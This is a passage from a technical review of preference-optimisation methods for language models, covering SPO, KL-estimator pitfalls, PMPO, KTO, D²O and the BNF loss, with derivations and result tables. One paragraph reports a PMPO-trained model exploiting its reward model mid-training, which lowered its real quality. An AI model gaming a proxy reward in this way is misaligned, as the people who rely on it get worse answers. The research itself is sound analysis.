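| | TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 48.5 |

DPO and IPO lost several points on the earlier skills, while MPO maintained or improved them but scored about one point lower than DPO on TruthfulQA. The gains on HellaSwag and GSM8K would be expected from an anchor that continues to train on the original data. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of MPO's loss, because MPO kept training on HellaSwag or MetaMathQA examples and DPO and IPO did not. DPO might have retained as much if it had also trained on the same stored data, but that comparison is missing.

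### What stored samples leave unpenalised

*Soft Preference Optimization* makes the opposite choice and pays for fresh samples. The preference part of *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024), or SPO, is

$$-\frac1\alpha\log\sigma\!\Big(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\Big),$$

which at $\alpha=1$ is the same $-\log q_\theta$ that MPO uses early in training. Larger values of $\alpha$ leave the final policy more varied. If rewards follow the Bradley-Terry model and the data cover all responses, the minimum is a softmax of the rewards divided by $\alpha$.

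The second part is a reverse KL to the reference model. Every $T$ steps, SPO generates a batch of responses from the current policy and reuses it until the next batch. At each position of each response, it computes the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then sums the results.

Forward KL, estimated from stored samples, mainly penalises forgetting, while reverse KL, estimated from fresh samples, mainly penalises novelty. MPO's term, a forward KL, penalises a new response only for the probability it takes from the stored ones. If the policy gives such a response a probability of 5% and scales the rest down in proportion, the forward KL is about 0.05, whether the reference model gave it one in ten thousand or one in a trillion. The reverse KL is 0.26 in the first case and 1.18 in the second.

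The gap is wider in practice because language models generate text token by token. A loss on stored responses directly constrains the next token only in the contexts that those responses contain. Once the policy has begun an answer that resembles none of them, the loss limits what comes next only through parameters shared across contexts. Fresh samples bring these contexts into the loss, but they leave out almost everything that the policy has stopped producing.

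An ablation of SPO compares several anchors on Llama-2 7B, using preference pairs from AlpacaFarm. The win rates are against the fine-tuned starting model, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Anchor | Samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the preferred response | stored pairs | 54.1% |
| KL to the reference model, token by token | stored pairs | 59.7% |
| KL to the reference model, importance-weighted | stored pairs | 59.9% |
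| KL to the reference model, token by token | fresh from the policy | 60.8% |

The plain likelihood term did much worse than any KL to the reference model. Fresh samples improved on the best result with stored pairs by only about one point, which is within the sampling error of a benchmark with about 800 prompts. These experiments did not test stored responses from the reference model or its training data, which MPO uses. In the main comparison, the full version of SPO, which also gives more weight to pairs of more probable responses, won 61.6%, and DPO won 59.2%. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, which was chosen using the same test. These results make it hard to call the extra generation worthwhile, and *Soft Preference Optimization* names the computation it requires as the method's main limitation.

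### When a KL estimate minimises the wrong divergence

Fresh samples do not guarantee that training reduces the reverse KL. The SPO paper describes its token-by-token estimate as biased but accepts it for its lower variance. The estimated value is unbiased, however, when responses are sampled from the current policy. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that the KL between whole responses equals the expected sum of the token-level KLs along the policy's own samples. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, use the same idea to build an unbiased estimator with lower variance. SPO's estimate becomes biased when training keeps using a batch after the policy that generated it has changed.

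A second error is in the gradient. Changing the probability of an early token changes which contexts the policy reaches later, and therefore the KL at later tokens. Automatic differentiation of the token-level sum misses this effect because it treats the sampled response as fixed. Tang and Munos point out that a token-level loss gives at best part of the gradient of the KL over whole responses.

They describe a more surprising mistake in common reinforcement-learning code. Let $y$ be a sample from the policy. Two popular unbiased estimates of the reverse KL, which the literature calls K1 and K3, are

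$$\mathrm{K1}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)},\qquad \mathrm{K3}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}-1.$$

K3 has the same mean as K1 and usually a much lower variance. Many programs put one of them in the loss and differentiate it. The gradient of K1 is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which averages to zero over the policy's samples, so the supposed penalty adds noise and nothing else. K3 contributes one further term:

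$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[-\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

Differentiating K3 thus minimises the forward KL. A likelihood loss on stored reference samples minimises the same divergence, but this code does so by reweighting samples from the policy. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm for reasoning models, also differentiates K3 as a term in its loss.

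Reversing the direction of the KL changes the optimal policy. With a reverse KL, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. With a forward KL, it is $\beta\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/(\lambda-r)$, where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In the four-output example, if W has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the two policies nearly agree at $\beta=0.5$, with W at about 65% in both. At $\beta=0.1$, the three other outputs together keep 0.02% under the reverse KL and 7.8% under the forward KL, so the forward KL preserves much more of the reference model's range under the same nominal penalty.

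Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the practical effect by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems with automatically checked answers. An implementation can add the estimate to the loss and differentiate it, or subtract it from the reward without differentiating it. Only K1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the reverse KL, and the runs that used it were stable. K1 in the loss often led to instability, and K3 in the reward to partial or complete collapse.

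K3 in the loss was also stable, which Shah and colleagues attribute to the token-level forward KL it minimises. Its contexts come from the policy's samples, so it also constrains the policy in contexts that stored responses would not cover. But K1 in the reward gave better models. At $\beta=0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on maths tests and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. This favours a true reverse KL when the policy trains on its own samples, but it is not decisive, because the same $\beta$ does not penalise the two directions equally strongly, and weaker penalties generally gave better scores in these runs. The rewards also only marked answers as correct or incorrect, and such rewards behave differently from a learned reward or a preference pair.

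They also ran asynchronous training, with responses from a policy several updates old. This biases the gradient in all four arrangements. Putting K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss still stabilised runs that were unstable without a KL term, and K1 in the reward again produced the better models. The KL term can therefore still be a useful anchor when samples are slightly stale, which lends some support to SPO's reuse of each batch over many steps.

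## Learning from accepted and rejected responses separately: PMPO

DPO and Maximum Preference Optimization both need two responses to the same prompt. But feedback is often a verdict on a single response, such as when a program fails its tests or a reviewer flags an answer as unsafe. Abdolmaleki and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed PMPO for this kind of feedback and presented it at ICLR 2025. The name stands for preference-based MPO. Here MPO means maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, a 2018 reinforcement-learning algorithm unrelated to Maximum Preference Optimization.

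### From success to weighted likelihood

Each response either succeeds or fails. Write $S$ for success and $s(y)=p(S\mid y,x)$ for the probability that response $y$ to prompt $x$ succeeds. Abdolmaleki and colleagues maximise the chance that a response from the policy succeeds, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)]$. For any distribution $q$ over responses, the logarithm of that chance splits into two parts:

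$$\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[s(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,s(y)}{q(y\mid x)}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\pi(y\mid S,x)\big).$$

Here $p_\pi(y\mid S,x)$ is the distribution of the policy's successful responses. A KL divergence is never negative, so the first part is a lower bound on the left-hand side. Expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure in statistics, raises this bound in two steps.

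The E-step sets the policy to the reference model and picks the $q$ that makes the KL zero. By Bayes' rule this is

$$\hat q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,s(y)}{\bar s},\qquad \bar s=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s(y)].$$

The M-step holds $\hat q$ fixed and maximises the bound over the policy. Only $\log\pi_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\frac{s(y)}{\bar s}\,\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

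This is supervised fine-tuning on the reference model's own samples, with each sample weighted by its probability of success. With accept/reject labels, the weights are one and zero, so the objective is the average log-probability of the accepted responses. If a numerical score $f$ replaces the labels, weights proportional to $\exp(f/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a temperature, give the exponentially weighted fine-tuning that Jiao and colleagues derived from the RLHF optimum.

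In the four-output example, suppose annotators always accept W, never accept L, and accept A and B half the time. The reference model then succeeds 40% of the time. One exact round of EM gives probabilities of 0.50 for W, 0 for L, 0.375 for A and 0.125 for B, and the success rate rises to 75%.

### Success as one minus failure

So far the rejected responses drop out of the loss. To bring them in, Abdolmaleki and colleagues use the fact that the probabilities of success and failure sum to one. Write $u(y)=1-s(y)$ for the rejection probability and $\bar u$ for its average under the reference model. Substituting $s=1-u$ into the M-step gives

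$$\frac{1}{\bar s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\frac{1}{\bar s}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[u(y)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first expectation is the negative forward KL plus a constant. The second is $\bar u$ times the average log-probability of rejected responses. Dividing everything by $\bar u/\bar s$, which leaves the optimum for the prompt unchanged, turns the objective into

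$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\frac{1}{\bar u}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_r$ holds the rejected samples. The KL term and its direction both come out of the algebra. Its exact weight, $1/\bar u$, differs from prompt to prompt: it is low where the reference model mostly fails and has to change a lot, and high where there is little to remove. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with one constant, $\beta$, and combine the two forms of the M-step into the final objective, which training maximises:

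$$\mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta;x)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_a}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}_r}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

$\mathcal{D}_a$ holds the accepted samples, and $\alpha$, between zero and one, divides the weight between accepted and rejected samples. The two sets need not come from the same prompts or be the same size, and either can be empty. The PMPO paper suggests $\alpha=0.5$ when both kinds of label are equally reliable, and a larger $\beta$ when the loss relies more on rejections. According to the derivation, $\beta$ should go to zero as $\alpha$ goes to one, but the paper keeps the two settings independent.

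When the only feedback is rejected responses, PMPO still learns from good ones, because the KL term is a likelihood loss on everything the reference model produces. The push-down term then lowers the probability of the rejected responses.

### How large β has to be

The condition on $\beta$ for a single pair is much weaker when the rejected samples come from the reference model. The following derivation is original to this report.

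Suppose that annotators accept response $y$ with probability $s(y)$. Accepted samples then follow the distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,s/\bar s$ and rejected ones $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,u/\bar u$. Collecting everything that multiplies $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ in the objective gives the coefficient

$$k(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\Big[\beta+\alpha\,\frac{s(y)}{\bar s}-(1-\alpha)\,\frac{u(y)}{\bar u}\Big].$$

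As in the worked example, the optimum is proportional to $k(y)$ and exists only if $k(y)$ is positive for every response that the reference model can produce. Ignoring the acceptance term, that means

$$\beta>(1-\alpha)\,\frac{u(y)}{\bar u}.$$

The reference probability cancels, so a long response with a tiny probability needs no larger $\beta$ than a short one. The condition depends on how much more often annotators reject a response than they reject the average one. The acceptance term relaxes this condition only for responses that annotators sometimes accept.

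In the example, the average rejection probability is 0.6. With rejections only ($\alpha=0$), L requires $\beta$ above $1/0.6\approx1.67$, while A and B require only 0.83. The optimum moves as follows:

| β, rejections only | W | L | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1.67 (limit) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
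| below 1.67 | no optimum | | | |

The limiting row is the EM solution from accepted samples. The derivation gives a KL weight of exactly $1/\bar u$, so the theoretically correct $\beta$ is on the edge of stability whenever some response always fails. In practice, $\beta$ should be slightly higher, which leaves the policy with a small probability of producing responses that annotators reject.

The coefficient has another consequence. Because $u=1-s$, the bracket is a linear function of $s(y)$, so the optimum always has the form

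$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\big(s(y)-V\big),$$

with a single number $V$. When annotators accept half of the samples, $V=1-\alpha-\beta/2$. The two settings of PMPO therefore act on the optimum through one dial, at least when all samples come from the reference model. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study the same dial directly. There $V$ is the baseline that they subtract from every reward. In PMPO, a finite optimum requires that every response have an acceptance probability above $V$.

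### Tests on functions and simulated bodies

Abdolmaleki and colleagues compared three versions of PMPO: accepted samples only ($\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$), rejected samples only ($\alpha=0$, $\beta=2$), and both ($\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.5$). In most experiments they drew four samples per prompt or state, labelled the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected, and periodically replaced the reference model with the current policy.

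The first experiments used three standard test functions for optimisers (Rosenbrock, Sphere and Schwefel), where a sample is a point and its score is the function's value there. All three versions reached the optimum, including the one trained only on the worse half of the samples. DPO, trained on the best and worst of every four samples, did about as well as the combined version.

The next experiments used the DeepMind Control Suite, physics simulations in which a policy makes humanoid figures stand, walk and run, or manipulates objects. A value network, trained alongside the policy, ranked four proposed actions in each state. PMPO matched or beat the original MPO algorithm, and again did well when it learned from rejected actions alone. DPO worked well when the policy chose among discrete actions. With continuous actions drawn from a Gaussian, it needed a regularisation setting of 20, learned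 slowly and ended with worse policies. Giving both methods all four actions instead of two made little difference.

On the same tasks they varied $\beta$ from 0 to 2:

- With accepted samples only, the value hardly mattered.
- With rejected samples only, learning needed a $\beta$ above about 1, and with no KL term the policy could quickly collapse.
- With both, the policy learned over a wider range, but needed more than about 0.5 for the best results on all tasks.

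The strict threshold is higher under the population condition. If half of the samples fail, an action that always fails requires $\beta$ above 2 when training on rejections alone and above 1 in combined training. Abdolmaleki and colleagues set the default for rejections alone at exactly 2. Their combined default of 0.5 corresponds to $V=0.25$. Under top-two-of-four labelling, roughly the worst third of the reference model's samples have an acceptance probability below 0.25, so in theory the loss has no optimum.

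The runs could work anyway for two reasons. Training takes a limited number of steps before the reference model changes. A network also cannot easily make one response less likely without doing the same to similar responses, and the rejection rate of the whole group is closer to the average, where the threshold with rejections alone is $\beta=1$. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the same threshold in their rule of thumb for rejected-only training of language models, which is that $\beta$ should exceed $1-\alpha$. This is the lowest possible threshold, and it is sufficient only if every response is equally likely to be rejected.

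### Masking bad data in robot stacking

The clearest numbers come from an offline experiment in which a simulated robot arm has to arrange coloured blocks, using only camera images and its own joint readings. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a value function on 140,000 stored episodes of mixed quality. They used it to label the steps of the first 40,000, so each state came with one action and one label. They had no reference model whose probabilities they could compute, so they estimated the KL term with a likelihood loss on all 140,000 episodes, which is ordinary behaviour cloning.

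| Training signal | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on all episodes | 24 |
| Accepted steps and cloning | 26 |
| Accepted steps only | 27 |
| Rejected steps and cloning | 77 |
| Accepted and rejected steps and cloning | 93 |

Imitating every episode reproduces the bad ones too, and there are too few accepted steps to learn from alone. Adding rejected steps to cloning more than triples the reward, because they cancel what the policy learns from imitating bad behaviour. Accepted steps add another 16 points, but only when the rejected steps are also included.

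Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that they built the dataset to make this effect strong, and they expect a weaker one in more natural settings. The value function was trained on all 140,000 episodes and could presumably have labelled them all too. Fine-tuning on the accepted steps from the whole set would have been a stronger baseline than using only those from the first 40,000 episodes. Still, the comparison resembles a common situation with language models, where developers have a lot of unlabelled text of uneven quality and a limited number of complaints.

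PMPO's stated limitation is that it needs a good estimate of the KL term. If the term can't be calculated exactly from both models' probabilities, learning from rejected responses requires many samples from the reference model. In the stacking task, the stored episodes supplied these samples. Someone with only flagged responses and access to a model's text output would have to generate a large set of samples before running PMPO.

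### The language-model experiment

For the language test, Abdolmaleki and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each of about 4,000 steps used 128 prompts with four responses each. A reward model trained on human preferences ranked the responses, and PMPO treated the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. They trained with DPO on only the best and worst of the four, and also ran PMPO on just those two.

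They report the results as training curves. All three versions of PMPO raised the reward. The combined version learned faster than either half and was competitive with DPO. The effect of $\beta$ was the same as in the control tasks. GPT-4 preferred the PMPO-trained model's answers to those of the original Gemma, but the original Gemma is a weak opponent because it had no instruction tuning. The experiment compares PMPO with DPO mainly by the reward that both were optimising.

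The combined version was also the quickest to exploit the reward model. In the middle of training it picked up what Abdolmaleki and colleagues call a pathological behaviour, and its win rate in GPT-4's comparisons dropped while it went on optimising the reward. The moving reference model makes this less surprising. At $V=0$ with half of the samples accepted, one exact round doubles the probability of a response that always passes. Ten rounds can multiply it by about a thousand. The anchor limits each round but not the distance from the original Gemma. (He and colleagues, who also use a moving reference, keep a second penalty towards the initial policy.)

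A short calculation, again original to this report, suggests that the combined version learned faster because its updates were less noisy. The rejections add no information here, since once two of the four samples are labelled "accepted", the other two must be rejected. Right after each update of the reference model, the policy equals the reference model, so the gradient of the KL term is zero. The average gradient of the log-probability over the policy's own samples is also zero, so adding the same constant to every sample's weight does not change the expected step. The accepted-only version weights the four samples ½, ½, 0 and 0, and the rejected-only version weights them 0, 0, −½ and −½. These weights differ by the constant ½, so both versions take the same step on average. The combined version uses ¼, ¼, −¼ and −¼, which gives the same average step with roughly half the variance. This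 argument covers only the start of each round, and it would not apply to the stacking task, where the rejections do add information.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measures how much the positive and negative parts of losses other than PMPO's each drive Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B towards the end point of a training run. In DPO, when the end point lay outside the training distribution, the positive part dominated early and the negative part later. In PPO, the positive part pointed towards the end point throughout, and the negative part mainly offset the positive part. The value of rejected responses thus depends on the algorithm and the stage of training, so a fixed $\alpha$ may not suit a whole run.

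### Dreamer 4 and the reversed KL

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) later applied PMPO outside language, in training Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Dreamer 4 first uses the recordings to learn a simulator of the game and a policy that imitates the players. It then improves the policy with the PMPO loss by playing inside the simulator, without playing the real game.

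An action counts as accepted if its estimated return is at least as high as the value network's prediction for the state, and as rejected otherwise. The size of the difference has no effect. Hafner and colleagues chose PMPO because their agent trains on 20 tasks with returns on different scales, and using only the sign of the difference gives the tasks equal focus without normalisation. They set $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.3$, and report that the balance between the three terms is highly robust.

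They changed only the anchor, to the reverse direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{prior}})$, with a frozen copy of the imitating policy as the prior. They say this better constrains the policy to reasonable behaviour. A reverse KL is enough here because the rejected actions come from the current policy and not from stored data. Penalising novelty also makes sense in a simulator, because a policy that tries things no player ever did may reach situations that the simulator renders wrongly and collect rewards that don't exist in the real game.

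In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Hafner and colleagues describe it as the first agent to reach diamonds purely from offline data. An agent that fine-tuned the vision-language model Gemma 3 to imitate the same recordings made the iron pickaxe in 11% of games. Training inside the simulator consistently improved on imitation, and the improvement was larger for harder items. These comparisons are between reinforcement learning and imitation, so they show that PMPO works in a large system, but not that it works better than another policy loss.

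### Other ways to use single verdicts

PMPO has a threshold on $\beta$ because it pairs an unbounded push-down term with an anchor that grows only linearly in the log-probability. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out a close relative, IPO, that does not have this problem. At $\alpha=0.5$, PMPO's maximum-likelihood and push-down terms match IPO's up to a factor, but the regularisers differ. If both responses in each pair come from the reference model, IPO's squared margin estimates twice the *variance* of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ across responses, whereas PMPO's forward KL is the *average* of $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta)$.

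This hardly matters for small changes to the policy, because the KL is then about half the variance. But when the log-probability of a rejected response falls far, the variance grows with the square of the fall, while the KL grows only in proportion to it. A squared penalty outgrows a linear push at any positive weight, so IPO has no threshold. However, IPO needs paired responses, and its penalty covers only two responses at a time.

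Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes unpaired labels, as PMPO does, and lets the push fade instead of balancing it. *Direct Image-to-Modern Vietnamese Translation of Han-Nom Manuscripts via Multimodal RLHF Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to old Vietnamese texts, gives the losses for a desirable response $y_D$ and an undesirable one $y_U$ as

$$\ell_D=1-\sigma\big(\beta[z(y_D)-\hat D]\big),\qquad \ell_U=1-\sigma\big(\beta[\hat D-z(y_U)]\big),\qquad z(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

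$\hat D$ is an average log-ratio over the batch. Although it originated as a KL estimate, training treats it as a constant, so it doesn't pull the policy towards the reference model. It only shifts the point from which the loss measures gains and losses. Both losses stay between zero and one. At $\beta=0.1$, an undesirable response whose log-ratio has fallen 30 below $\hat D$ receives less than a fifth of the initial push, so the loss doesn't need an anchor to prevent runaway decreases. The upward push on a *desirable* response also weakens when the response has become very improbable, where a correction would be most useful.

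### Distributional dispreference optimisation

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, reached rejected-only training from another direction. They distrust the preferred responses in safety data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of answers to risky questions, both responses are unsafe in 47% of pairs, and "preferred" then only means less bad. A loss that raises the likelihood of such responses teaches some of the harm it should remove. Their method, distributional dispreference optimisation (D²O), discards the human-preferred responses and contrasts each rejected one with $K$ responses that the model generates itself:

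$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{D^2O}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{r^-}(y_i\mid x)}-\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{r^+}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

The two reference models $\pi_{r^-}$ and $\pi_{r^+}$ can differ, but in the main experiments both are the original model. This $\alpha$ weights the push-down term and is not PMPO's trade-off parameter.

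If the $K$ responses came from the reference model, their average log-ratio would estimate $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The expression inside the sigmoid would then be PMPO's rejected-only objective, with $\beta/\alpha$ in place of PMPO's $\beta$, and the sigmoid would add a gradient weight that shrinks as the margin grows. Duan and colleagues instead sample responses with one of eleven instructions in front of the question, such as a request to avoid harmful content, and drop the instruction during training and testing. The first term therefore moves the policy towards the answers it gives when instructed to behave well.

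The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts with $K=11$ and $\alpha=\beta=0.1$. The table shows harmfulness (lower is better) and helpfulness (higher is better), both scored by reward models trained on the same dataset. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the original Alpaca's when asked to prioritise harmlessness.

| Method | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Win rate |
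|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent on rejected responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20.1% |
| DPO, human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32.4% |
| DPO, human pairs, full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40.2% |
| DPO, human rejected and self-generated preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52.4% |
| D²O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 61.8% |
| D²O without self-generated responses | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34.3% |
| D²O without the instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 21.8% |

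D²O reduced harmfulness more than DPO did, even though DPO used over twenty times as many human labels. The D²O model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall, but the model was less helpful than the original. Two annotators who rated responses to 200 prompts blind also found it the least harmful, and about as helpful as DPO trained on the full dataset.

The last row of the table shows that without the instructions, D²O barely improves on Alpaca, even though it uses the same rejected responses and still trains on self-generated ones. Most of the benefit therefore depends on good examples, which the model generates when given a suitable prompt. This is cheaper than collecting human labels, but it requires a model that can already produce better responses when prompted. PMPO similarly depends on its reference model, because removing the bad responses helps only if good ones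 remain.

Duan and colleagues attribute the lead over DPO on the same data to averaging. The loss compares a rejected response with the mean of eleven samples, so one bad sample has little effect. Their proof that this gives an upper bound on DPO's preference probability relies on an inequality that holds for $\log\sigma$ but not for $\sigma$ in general, because $\sigma$ is concave only for positive arguments. The loss uses $\log\sigma$, so the argument still holds in practice. Averaging matters particularly for helpfulness. With few samples, harmfulness fell but so did helpfulness, and both were best at $K=9$. Generating the samples takes the most compute. Generating them during training hardly helped, with a win rate of 61.8% either way, so one can produce them all beforehand.

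The results on two newer models were mixed. D²O lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen2-1.5B from 5.61 to −3.81, compared with 4.30 under DPO and −0.71 after plain fine-tuning on the self-generated responses. Phi-3-mini, which had already had preference training, went from −14.93 to −15.13 with D²O. Plain fine-tuning lowered its score further, to −15.50, and also produced a more helpful model than D²O did. On Alpaca, however, the same fine-tuning had reduced the MMLU score from 38.6 to 27.0, and D²O avoided this loss of knowledge.

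## Setting a target for every token: the bidirectional negative feedback loss

PMPO uses a KL term to limit its push on rejected responses, and training has no optimum if the weight of that term is too low. *As Simple as Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Xu et al., 2025) instead proposes the bidirectional negative feedback (BNF) loss, which weakens the push on a token once the token is less probable than it was under the reference model. The loss has the same form as ordinary fine-tuning, a cross-entropy at every position. It takes responses one at a time, each labelled preferred or dispreferred. "Feedback" here has its engineering meaning, a change that slows itself down (negative) or speeds itself up (positive), and doesn't refer to annotators' judgements.

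### Why the push does not let up

For a response of a single token with probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own score is $1-p$, which sets the strength of the push in either direction. A preferred token that climbs from 0.01 to 0.1 and then to 0.5 receives pushes of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.5, so training slows down as it succeeds. Mao and colleagues call this negative feedback. A dispreferred token that falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then to 0.01 receives pushes of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so each fall strengthens the next push. They call this positive feedback and argue that it causes the collapse of models trained on plain log-likelihoods.

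The push grows only modestly, since it can never exceed one. The larger problem is that the logarithmic push-down term has no floor, so the push never fades.

DPO limits the damage with a weight that shrinks as the margin between the two responses grows. Mao and colleagues argue that this fails on maths data, where the two responses in a pair may differ by a single token. In their example, two solutions share five tokens and then give the sum of 3 and 5 as either 8 (probability 0.8) or 7 (probability 0.05). The right answer is clearly more likely under the policy, but the log-probabilities differ by only 2.8 (1.2 in the paper, which uses base-ten logarithms). If the reference model had found both answers equally likely, DPO's weight at $\beta=0.1$ would have dropped only from 0.50 to 0.43. A larger $\beta$ would make the weight shrink sooner but could leave less similar pairs undertrained.

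### The dynamic target distribution

At position $i$ of a response, let $p_i$ be the policy's probability for the token $y_i$ that actually stands there, and $r_i$ the reference model's. The target distribution is

$$f_i(y_i)=\min\!\Big(\frac{p_i}{r_i},\,1\Big),\qquad f_i(t)=\frac{1-f_i(y_i)}{1-p_i}\,\pi_\theta(t\mid x,y_{<i})\quad\text{for every other token }t,$$

and the loss is a cross-entropy with a sign, averaged over the length of the response:

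$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BNF}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\frac{s(y)}{|y|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} f_i(t)\,\log\pi_\theta(t\mid x,y_{<i})\Big],$$

where $s(y)$ is $+1$ for a preferred response and $-1$ for a dispreferred one. The target changes as the policy changes, hence "dynamic", but each gradient step treats it as a constant. (The code printed in the paper lacks the leading minus sign, so anyone who copies it has to restore the sign or reverse the labels.)

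The same rule gives the target for both preferred and dispreferred responses. Training moves the policy towards the target on preferred responses and away from it on dispreferred ones. If the policy gives a token a probability $p_i$ at least as high as the reference model's $r_i$, that token's target is one and every other token's is zero. Training on the token is then ordinary fine-tuning if the response is preferred, and the exact reverse if it is dispreferred. If $p_i$ is below $r_i$, the token's target is $p_i/r_i$, and the other tokens in the vocabulary share the rest in proportion to their current probabilities under the policy.

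At each position, the loss uses only one number from the reference model, the probability it assigns to the token in the response. One could compute these probabilities once and store them before training, as with DPO.

Suppose the four outputs in the example are a four-token vocabulary, and the probability of L, the dispreferred token, has fallen from 0.40 to 0.15. L's target is $0.15/0.40=0.375$. The remaining 0.625 is split among the other three tokens, whose probabilities sum to 0.85, so each one's target is its probability times $0.625/0.85\approx0.735$. The gradient of a cross-entropy with respect to a token's score is the token's probability minus its target. Because L is dispreferred, the sign flips, so a descent step changes each score by the token's probability minus its target, times the learning rate.

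| | W | L | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Current policy | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Target for L | 0.331 | 0.375 | 0.221 | 0.074 |
| Change in score | +0.119 | −0.225 | +0.079 | +0.026 |

The plain log-likelihood would lower L's score by 0.85 here, almost four times as much. If W then appears in a preferred response, its target is one, because its probability of 0.45 is above its reference value of 0.20. The step raises its score by 0.55, as fine-tuning would.

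In general the push on the token in the response has strength

$$|p_i-f_i(y_i)|=\begin{cases}1-p_i & \text{if } p_i\ge r_i,\\[2pt] p_i\,\dfrac{1-r_i}{r_i} & \text{if } p_i<r_i.\end{cases}$$

The push on a dispreferred token is strongest where the policy's probability equals the reference model's, and it falls linearly on both sides. With a reference probability of 0.5, a dispreferred token with policy probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 receives pushes of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, whereas the log-likelihood gives 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. Below the reference probability, the push equals that of unlikelihood training multiplied by the reference model's odds against the token.

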